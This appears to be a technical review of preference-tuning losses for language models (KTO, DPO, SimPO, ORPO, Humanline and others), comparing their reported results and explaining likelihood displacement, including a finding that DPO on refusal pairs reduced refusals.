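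Conditional SFT fails the test because it uses the ordinary SFT loss, whose value varies from model to model. The version of SLiC that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested also fails, because neither part of its loss includes a reference model. One part penalizes the model when the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by less than a fixed margin, and the other is an SFT term.

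This definition is much looser than prospect theory. A HALO needs a reference point and a value function that never falls, but not loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. The definition also separates losses that perform alike. IPO did about as well as DPO in the summarisation tests by Tang and colleagues, but it is not a HALO if treated pair by pair, as in the proof for DPO, because its value would fall once the gap passed the target. The version of SLiC in those tests used a reference model, so it counts as a HALO.

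### Training with rewards of +1 and −1

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether HALOs work better by comparing two of them, DPO and a variant of PPO, with two non-HALOs, conditional SFT and SLiC. They trained four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined three preference datasets, Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's answer was better than the response SFT would have used as its target.

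The PPO variant was offline and never updated its snapshot. It gave preferred responses a reward of +1 and rejected ones −1, without using a reward model.

The two HALOs matched or beat the other methods at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only for the Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters. None of the methods improved much on SFT in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The PPO variant matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama, where it did significantly worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that preference data might be unnecessary if the loss has a good enough inductive bias.

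The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the rewards of +1 and −1 are the same preference labels that DPO received, written as numbers. Neither method used a trained reward model, so the experiment didn't compare a simple reward with a richer one. The result does suggest that a model can learn about as much from a loss that ignores which responses were paired, at least below 30 billion parameters. A control with random rewards would have shown how much the labels contributed.

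Four methods are also too few to isolate the effect of one property. Both HALOs compare the policy with a frozen reference model and the other two methods don't, so the reference model alone could explain the results. Tuning may also have mattered, since conditional SFT and SLiC ran with the same general settings as DPO, while the PPO variant got several adjustments that had made it more stable, including an unusually wide clipping range of 0.25 to 4.

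### The KTO loss

Because the PPO variant was unstable and fell behind on the largest model, Ethayarajh and colleagues designed a new loss from the value function itself. KTO needs only a response and a label that marks it as desirable or undesirable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}, \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta z_0 - s_\theta(x,y)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}, \end{cases} \qquad z_0 = \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

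The loss falls when a desirable response's implicit reward rises above the reference point $\beta z_0$, or when an undesirable response's implicit reward falls below it. The loss uses the logistic function $\sigma$ in place of prospect theory's power function, which is numerically unstable in training. A higher $\beta$ makes the value level off sooner, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the desirable and undesirable examples.

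Estimating $z_0$ exactly would require slow sampling from the policy. KTO instead matches each prompt with a response to a different prompt in the same batch, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. The intuition is that a crude change, which raises the probability of good responses along with much else, also raises $z_0$, which cancels the gain. However, although $z_0$ affects how strongly each example counts, no gradient passes through it, so training never lowers it directly.

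KTO differs most from DPO on examples the policy gets badly wrong. Let $u$ be the implicit reward minus the reference point. KTO's gradient for an example is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which is 0.25 when $u$ is 0, about 0.10 when $u$ is ±2, and less than 0.01 when $u$ is ±5. KTO therefore learns little from either the easiest or the hardest examples, whereas DPO gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the policy ranks it.

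Despite its origin, KTO is not loss-averse by default, since $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest putting more weight on undesirable examples for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

### KTO against DPO

When SFT came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size in the same set of Pythia and Llama models. Without SFT, KTO did significantly better on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models. DPO's responses became much longer in that setting and often rambled, while KTO's stayed about the same length. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

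KTO also did well with less information. Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant with only one response per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. As judged by GPT-4, this model beat the SFT targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO and 65.2% for KTO with all the data. These differences are within the margin of error, which suggests that KTO did about as well with much less data. In another test, on Llama-7B, they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and raised $\lambda_D$ (to at most 13.33) to compensate. KTO still did at least as well as DPO, though this is less impressive than it sounds because no method had improved much on SFT at that size.

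The use of GPT-4 as a judge probably doesn't explain KTO's results. Human annotators preferred the KTO model's answer to the SFT target 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time, with 214 comparisons for each. This gap was statistically significant and larger than in GPT-4's judgements. But GPT-4 was a rough substitute for human annotators, agreeing with their individual judgements only 66% to 69% of the time.

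Ethayarajh and colleagues found the largest differences when they trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the UltraFeedback dataset. They also changed parts of the KTO loss one at a time. The scores below are percentages on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
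| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with $-\log\sigma$ in place of $1-\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of $\sigma$ | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with $\lambda_D = 0.5$ | 47.0 | 30.5 |

These runs are better evidence for inductive bias than the first experiment, because they changed one part of the loss and kept the same starting model and data. With $-\log\sigma$, the loss keeps putting a large weight on examples that the policy gets badly wrong, as DPO does, and the scores fall almost to DPO's level. Most of KTO's lead on these two benchmarks therefore seems to depend on the shape of the loss.

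The last row fits poorly with the comparison to human psychology. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 0.5 makes undesirable examples count twice as much as desirable ones, which is close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of human loss aversion, but it lowers the BBH score by 22 points.

The size of KTO's lead is also open to doubt. Across six benchmarks, DPO raised the average score only from 35.9 to 36.1, compared with 39.9 for KTO, so the DPO run may have had poor settings. Despite KTO's higher average, its score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 36.3 to 31.2.

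### Why the same labels might teach KTO more

Ethayarajh and colleagues think KTO's advantage comes partly from how it handles noisy labels. If a response is labeled "desirable" but has a very low implicit reward, the label may be a mistake, and KTO gives it little weight. But KTO can also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. They therefore expect DPO to do better when the labels are clean and consistent, and KTO to do better when they are not.

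KTO and DPO also treat disagreement among labellers differently. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer response A to response B, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal DPO policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model made B 100 times as likely as A, B would still be 1.7 times as likely as A after training. KTO with equal weights keeps raising the probability of A relative to B, because A is the desirable response in most of the comparisons.

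Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as a better worst case for KTO, since DPO can end up favouring the minority's choice. But DPO's answer is also the RLHF optimum, which is designed to balance a weak preference against the reference model. KTO's update has no such balance point. If A and B are the only responses and the reference point stays fixed, each update moves more probability to A, even though 40% of people prefer B. The two losses would therefore teach different behaviour from the same labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority, as KTO does here, conflicts with many theories of fairness.

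KTO also assumes a model of human preferences. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) criticises it for assuming prospect theory, much as DPO assumes Bradley–Terry. Labelling each response separately does not by itself solve the problem of cyclic preferences.

### An explanation without psychology

Learning from separate good and bad labels may work for a purely statistical reason. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, considered an ordinary classifier that uses the implicit reward to predict whether a response is good. Writing $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, they proved that

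$$-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(s_w) - \log\sigma(-s_l).$$

The left side is the DPO loss, and the right side is the classifier's loss on the same two responses. Training the classifier therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the classifier never compares the two responses.

Subtracting the same number from both implicit rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged but can bring the upper bound closer to it. The best number is halfway between the two rewards, which Jung and colleagues approximated with the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad responses. In their tests on models with 1.6 and 7 billion parameters, the classifier did worse than DPO without this shift and about as well with it. The shift plays the same role as KTO's reference point, so there is a good reason to have a reference point whether or not people think in gains and losses. The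 proof covers $-\log\sigma$ but not KTO's $1-\sigma$, so it can't explain the extra gain in the Zephyr runs.

Jung and colleagues also found that KTO improved on SFT only about half as much as DPO did on Anthropic-HH. They used the same settings throughout, which may have put KTO at a disadvantage because its best learning rate is usually higher.

More recent comparisons are mixed. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO and KTO using the same pool of training programs, each labeled by whether it passed its tests. The results differed by at most 1.2 percentage points on seven measures. This small gap fits the view that KTO's advantage comes from handling noisy labels, since test results are more consistent than human opinions, but it could have other causes.

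KTO did much better than DPO in one safety test in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The researchers trained OLMo-3-7B on preferences about cybercrime, without SFT first, and tested it on requests involving violence and physical harm. A moderation tool rated 76% of the KTO model's responses safe, compared with 58% of the DPO model's. KTO had also done better than DPO without SFT in the original study. Across all their tasks, however, Karouzos and colleagues found that how they adapted the model to the new domain mattered more than which loss they used. The most effective method was to train on preference pairs from the new domain, with a larger model's answers as the preferred responses.

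### Humanline

KTO leaves out the half of prospect theory that deals with probability, which says that people tend to give extreme outcomes too much weight. Offered a 60% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $100, a person might act as though the chances were 50% and 30%. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) used this bias to explain why on-policy training often works better than offline training. They argued that the policy's own responses are closer to what people perceive it as likely to produce than a fixed dataset is. Other researchers explain the advantage without psychology, for example by better coverage of possible responses.

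Liu and colleagues also argued that PPO's clipping already imitates human perception. They described a procedure that accepts or rejects tokens at random so that the accepted ones follow the probabilities people perceive. The random threshold depends on a constant $\gamma$, which measures how much a person distorts probability and is between 0 and 1 for most people. They generalised the procedure and proved that clipping is a special case.

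Liu and colleagues turn the random threshold into a fixed clipping range by letting the constant that represents human perception grow to infinity, far outside the human range. The theorem therefore shows that clipping belongs to a flexible family of rules that includes a model of human perception, but not that clipping itself resembles perception. They also assume that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of monetary outcomes, which they list as a limitation.

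The practical method has two parts and works with DPO, KTO or GRPO. Every $k$ steps, *humanline syncing* replaces the reference model with the policy from one step earlier. *Humanline clipping* limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before the loss is computed.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other models wrote the offline responses and the policy wrote the online ones, but the prompts came from the same dataset and the same reward model scored both sets of responses. The researchers measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. In each cell, the first number is the win rate corrected for length and the second is the raw win rate.

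| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 / 14.1 | 22.2 / 14.7 | 22.5 / 19.5 |
| DPO | 18.1 / 16.1 | 24.8 / 20.2 | 25.0 / 23.0 |
| GRPO | 15.5 / 12.6 | 25.2 / 18.1 | 25.1 / 18.8 |

With the length correction, the humanline changes closed the gap for all three losses. On the raw win rate, they nearly closed it for GRPO, closed more than half of it for DPO, and did little for KTO. The correction matters because judges tend to favour longer answers, and the humanline models wrote shorter ones. The DPO comparison is particularly well controlled, since the two offline runs used the same data, learning rate, $\beta$ and gradient limit.

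Most of the improvement came from syncing, but clipping was necessary to close the rest of the gap. Syncing could help through either of two simpler effects that have nothing to do with human perception. With a reference model only one step old, implicit rewards should stay near zero, so DPO's weight on every pair should stay near one half instead of shrinking as the policy learns. The policy can also move much further from its starting point.

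In a maths experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues sampled new responses every 64 steps instead of every step. Ordinary GRPO got significantly worse, but the humanline version reached the same 59.3% accuracy as fully online training. The responses still came from recent versions of the policy, so the result shows that humanline GRPO works with somewhat old data, not that it can learn maths equally well from any source. Syncing at every step also made training collapse here, and $k$ had to be between 12 and 24.

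Humanline did not make up for unsuitable data. When Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B with DPO on responses from a smaller Gemma model, humanline raised the length-corrected win rate from 56.6% to 67.5%, about the same as the 66.5% from online training. Its raw win rate was still lower than online training's, at 61.4% against 74.2%. On responses from Llama-3-8B, humanline raised the length-corrected rate from 48.6% to only 56.3%. Switching to the Gemma responses and keeping the ordinary DPO loss gave about the same improvement.

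## Do preference losses still differ when all are tuned equally?

KTO's largest lead over DPO may have come from poor settings for DPO, and the same doubt applies to many papers that introduce a new loss. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight preference losses over similar ranges of settings, most of the differences disappeared. This is the strongest evidence that the choice of loss matters little, although losses that compare two responses still did better in some tests than those that judge each response alone.

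### SimPO, ORPO and ASFT

Three of the eight losses do without a reference model. To avoid penalising a response merely for being long, they use the geometric mean of its token probabilities, $p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$. SimPO puts this into a DPO-style loss and adds a margin $\gamma$ by which the preferred response should lead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log p(y_w) - \beta\log p(y_l) - \gamma\big).$$

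ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds $o(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$, which is 0 when $p(y)$ is 0.5 and about 1.39 when it is 0.8. Both losses add a preference term to the SFT loss, so that a developer can train a base model in a single stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(o(y_w) - o(y_l)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\big[\log\sigma(o(y_w)) + \log\sigma(-o(y_l))\big].$$

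ORPO is pairwise and ASFT is pointwise. Because $\sigma(o(y))$ equals $p(y)$, ASFT's preference term is $-\log p(y_w) - \log(1-p(y_l))$. The first part, $-\log p(y_w)$, already raises the probability of the preferred response, as SFT does, and it also appears in ORPO's preference term. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore suspected that the extra SFT term was redundant and that a separate SFT stage would work better.

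The test used Llama 3.1 8B and AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. In its original one-stage form, ORPO had a length-corrected win rate of 14.8%. Running SFT first and then training on the preference term alone raised this to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. The same change raised ASFT's win rate less, from 14.5% to 16.4%. Comparing one-stage ORPO with DPO would therefore have measured the effect of the SFT stage as much as that of the loss. In a later test, 5 to 10% of the SFT data was enough for the losses to reach at least 95% of the score they achieved with all of it.

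The original ORPO and ASFT also lack DPO's $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues added it by multiplying the log-odds by $\beta$, so that $\beta = 1$ gives the original preference term. Tuning $\beta$ raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT, and raised ASFT's win rate on a summarisation task by 43.4 points. Much of ASFT's apparent weakness came from the missing $\beta$.

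### Results after tuning

The other five losses (DPO, IPO and the newer APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO) use a reference model. For each model and task, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of $\beta$ and usually four learning rates, then compared the best runs. The search was slightly uneven, since they tried only one learning rate for SimPO in the 8B chat test, and three for DPO and IPO in the Llama tests.

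The scores in the table are percentages. The summary scores are win rates against reference summaries, the chat scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the maths scores are average accuracy on six benchmarks. The first three columns of scores are for Llama models and the last is for Qwen2.5.

| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
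| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

No loss clearly beat DPO. ORPO's 1.4-point lead in the 8B chat test is small, given that each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. But the pairwise losses did perform differently in some tests. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on ArenaHard, another chat benchmark, while IPO scored 15.9%, although IPO did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2.

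In the 8B chat test, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, and the average gap was 5.1 points. If the type of loss made no difference, the probability of a complete split in this direction would be 1 in 70. The same split appeared on Mistral 7B and on maths with the 14B model, but there was no clear split on the two 3B tasks or on maths with a 7B model.

The pairwise losses still led at 8B when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the three best runs for each loss, so a few lucky settings don't explain the result. The lowest pairwise average was 25.7%, and the highest pointwise average was 22.8%. A more serious worry is that other differences between the two groups of losses could explain the gap. Comparing ORPO with ASFT helps to rule this out, because their preference terms use the same log-odds and differ only in whether they compare the two responses. ORPO, the pairwise loss, scored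 7.4 points higher in the 8B chat test. The researchers also built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each of two response-scoring methods used in other papers. On maths, the pairwise versions scored higher by 2.4 and 0.9 points with the 14B model and by 0.2 and 0.3 points with the 7B model.

### Why comparing responses could help

Gorbatovski and colleagues think the explanation is *prompt-specific bias*, a tendency for all the responses to one prompt to score higher than the responses to another. Suppose a model gives the preferred response to one prompt a score of 3 and the rejected response 1. For a second prompt, it gives the preferred response −0.25 and the rejected response 0.25. Only the first pair is in the right order. The table shows how hard a DPO-style pairwise loss and an ASFT-style pointwise loss would push on each score, measured by the size of the loss's derivative.

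| Pair (preferred, rejected) | Pairwise, both scores | Pointwise, preferred | Pointwise, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order (3, 1) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Wrong order (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The pairwise loss pushes about five times as hard on the pair in the wrong order. The pointwise loss pushes hardest on the rejected response of the first pair, because its score is above zero, even though the model already ranks that pair correctly. Lowering both of the first pair's scores by 2 would cut the pointwise loss on that pair from 1.36 to 0.63 without improving the ranking. The pairwise loss would stay the same because it depends only on the gap between the two scores.

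With a pointwise loss, correcting these averages takes up some of the model's limited capacity. If the task is very hard, the model cannot learn the difficult pairs with either type of loss, so the two do about equally well. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to both correct the averages and rank the pairs. The gap should therefore appear mainly at intermediate difficulty, where the model needs that capacity for the difficult pairs.

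Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced this pattern with tiny networks, which they trained on 1,600 artificial pairs and tested on another 400. Without prompt bias, every loss ranked the pairs equally well. When the researchers added the same amount to both responses' scores for half of the prompts, pairwise losses did better, most clearly in networks with three hidden units. The gap disappeared in networks with more than four hidden units. Cal-DPO, which adds a fixed target for each response's score to a DPO-style comparison, performed like the pointwise losses, which also fits the explanation.

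The part about difficulty is less convincing, because the researchers did not measure difficulty independently of the results. They count summarisation as easy for a 3B model and chat as hard, but labels assigned this way could explain almost any pattern of gaps. A better test would be to train much larger models on the same chat data. If the explanation is right, the gap should shrink again.

### How KTO compares

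KTO is a pointwise loss, yet it did well against DPO in its original tests. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO, but they tested a close relative, APO-Zero, whose loss for a pair is $-\sigma(s_\theta(x,y_w)) + \sigma(s_\theta(x,y_l))$. KTO's loss is the same, apart from a constant, when the two responses have equal weights and the reference point is zero.

In the Zephyr runs by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO without its reference point beat DPO by 9.5 points on GSM8K. After Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both losses, APO-Zero scored 3.7 points below DPO in the 8B chat test and slightly below it on GSM8K with both Qwen models. This is not a direct replication, because the models and some of the training data differed, but it makes it more likely that poor settings lowered DPO's score in the Zephyr runs. KTO's reference point is an average over a batch of prompts, so it cannot remove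 a bias specific to one prompt, though it might still help in other ways.

Newer studies that include KTO have not found a large advantage for it either. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared KTO with DPO on Qwen2.5 models trained on maths problems. On GSM8K, KTO scored 2.1 points higher than DPO with 1.5 billion parameters and 3.6 points lower with 7 billion. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap in DPO's favour on a 2-billion-parameter model. KTO beat the SFT model 57% of the time on summarisation and 59% on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, while DPO beat it 69% of the time on both. However, this study's version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so the loss alone may not explain the difference.

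Pointwise losses can still perform best. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* compares several losses on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. APO-Zero scored 15 to 20 points higher than SFT on an instruction-following test and had the best overall results on other tasks. The developers picked it before they tuned the learning rate and $\beta$, so another loss might have matched it after tuning. The result is also compatible with the Blur study's finding that neither type of loss has a clear advantage at 3B.

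### How easily each loss reaches its best score

Two losses can reach the same best score but take different numbers of runs to find it. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. They trained Phi-3 Medium on one safety dataset and tested it on prompts from another, with a separate reward model as the judge. At their best settings, the three losses had almost the same average score. In a direct comparison, SimPO's answers won 51.1% of the time and DPO's won 47.5%.

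The gap was larger at more ordinary settings. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared each method's 75th-percentile run, DPO's share of wins against SimPO fell to 44.3%. Many DPO runs had barely improved on SFT. A developer who can do only a few runs might therefore do better with SimPO, even though the two would be almost equal after a thorough search.

Such results depend on which settings a researcher includes. Ahrabian and colleagues tried DPO with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.5, while the best values in the Blur study's chat tests were between 0.003 and 0.01. Any loss will look harder to tune if the range includes more unsuitable values. SimPO also had more chances to get a high best score, with 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ against DPO's five values of $\beta$.

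Li's experiments show how much a comparison can go wrong without tuning. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, at what the paper calls their default settings. None of the alternatives beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. SimPO did significantly worse, scoring 38.2% on GSM8K compared with DPO's 49.8%. But Li ran SimPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1, whereas the best value Gorbatovski and colleagues found for maths on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 20.

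Surprisingly, the same settings gave SimPO the highest score of any method on Li's 7B model, 85.8% compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT. Much of this lead came from formatting, because the main score counted an answer only if it was in the expected format. With a more flexible check, SimPO scored about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3%.

In Li's comparison, ORPO's average was 4.1 points higher than DPO's, but with five runs per loss and a correction for 19 comparisons, the difference was not significant. The statistical test could therefore miss effects much larger than one percentage point, so the data don't establish Li's conclusion that changing the loss is worth only about that much.

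### Does the data matter more than the loss?

Ivison and colleagues concluded in 2024 that preference data mattered most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used during PPO. Larger datasets were not necessarily better, as DPO averaged 58.0 with about 9,000 pairs from HelpSteer and 58.1 with about 159,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The choice of prompts had a large effect only in a narrow setting, where training on GSM8K prompts with a large reward model raised accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. Adding more maths and coding prompts to the general mix did not improve the overall average.

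This ranking does not cleanly separate the reward signal from the form of the objective. The datasets differed in their prompts, responses and size as well as their labels, and the source of the responses is part of the form. A comparison within UltraFeedback, which rates each response overall and on separate qualities such as helpfulness, came closer to changing only the labels. Choosing the preferred responses by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall rating raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0. This 0.7-point gain equals the average gain from switching from DPO to PPO. It is also misleading to compare the 9.5-point range between the best and worst of 14 datasets with an average difference between two algorithms, because a range grows as researchers add more extreme cases.

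Newer studies have tested only parts of the ranking. Li ranks model size first, followed by the type of training, whether the model learns from its own responses, and finally the exact loss. This ranking agrees with the Blur study's finding that the loss has a small effect, but Li did not compare preference datasets of different quality.

Spangher and colleagues found much larger differences between algorithms. They ran more than 3,500 training runs and tuned each of 17 algorithms by searching over three settings, with three values for each. DPO beat PPO by 11 points on summarisation and 10 on helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Ivison and colleagues found that PPO did better than DPO. IPO matched DPO on summarisation, with a win rate of 69%, but its win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness was only 51%.

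These gaps are too large to be sampling error alone, even though each win rate comes from only 200 prompts and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. They may still reflect incomplete tuning. The best learning rate was often the smallest one in the search, so some algorithms might have done better with an even smaller one. Giving every algorithm the same number of runs doesn't ensure that each gets close to its best. The 2-billion-parameter model also sometimes collapsed into repetitive text, which could have affected some algorithms more than others.

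### Differences that average scores can hide

Models trained with different methods can have similar average scores but differ widely in safety. Ivison and colleagues used DPO and PPO to train models on the same preference labels for conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers choose between two models' answers. DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, while PPO lowered it to 79.4. The two models' overall averages differed by only 1.2 points.

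Models with high win rates can also be unpleasant to use. Lambert, who worked on the same study, described its PPO models in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high AlpacaEval scores, and warned readers not to trust that benchmark blindly. In Ahrabian and colleagues' comparison, the models' best scores were also similar, but SimPO's responses were 23% shorter than DPO's and its policy had a 21% lower KL divergence from the SFT model.

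The Blur study measured KL divergence but did not test safety or whether the models forgot earlier skills. Li did test models outside the training task. The 1.5B models trained on GSM8K differed by 19.3 points on that benchmark, but by only about half a point on harder maths problems and on the average of three general benchmarks. This is some evidence that the choice of loss caused little forgetting. However, the general benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense, and no model's average moved more than 0.3 points from its starting score.

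Such tests do not measure how a model responds to harmful requests. In one test of those responses, Karouzos and colleagues found the KTO model much safer than the DPO model.

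## What happens to responses that are not in the training data?

In one experiment, DPO training meant to make models refuse harmful requests made them refuse less often. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. The lost probability then goes to responses that no labeller has judged.

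In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

### How both responses can lose probability

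Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Each one is the direction in parameter space that raises that log-probability fastest. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(s_l - s_w)\,(g_w - g_l),$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the two implicit rewards. The optimiser steps in the opposite direction, so it moves the parameters by some positive multiple of $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the dot product of the step with its own gradient:

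$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The gap between the two responses' log-probabilities changes by $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss falls. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. Suppose there are two parameters, with $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$. In units of the step size, the preferred response's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected response's by −3, so the gap grows by 2.

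A DPO step can make the preferred response less likely because a language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so lowering the probability of one response can also lower that of a similar one. If the policy were instead a list of independently adjustable scores, one for each response, the step would raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's, and the preferred response would always become more likely.

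### When the two responses are similar

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $h$. Each token $z$ has its own vector, $W_z$, and the dot product $W_z\cdot h$ is the token's score. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Razin and colleagues analysed training as if the optimiser could adjust these vectors directly. When each response is a single token, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which raises the score of any token whose vector points the same way.

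Suppose the preferred answer is "No", with vector (−1, 1), and the rejected answer is "Never", with vector (−2, 1). The first number measures how affirmative a word is, and "Yes" is (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), so a step of length 1 in that direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and +1. If their probabilities were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, they become 0.28, 0.03 and 0.69. "No" is now eight times as likely as "Never", up from three times, but "Yes" is the most likely answer. Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which pushes "No" up, so the probability of "No" falls only if the step has the stronger effect.

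Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. In each run, they trained a model on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes". IPO gave similar results, so a finite target for the gap does not prevent displacement. Because these runs used a single prompt and one-token answers, they also show that displacement doesn't require a large dataset or long responses, contrary to some earlier explanations.

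For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings across all positions of each response, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, but uses hidden embeddings instead. In a test, models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a set's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

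### Training models to refuse

For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals always ranked above non-refusals. If both responses were of the same type, a separate reward model ranked them.

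After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, like "No" and "Never".

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores made refusals more common instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept. The filter tends to keep pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

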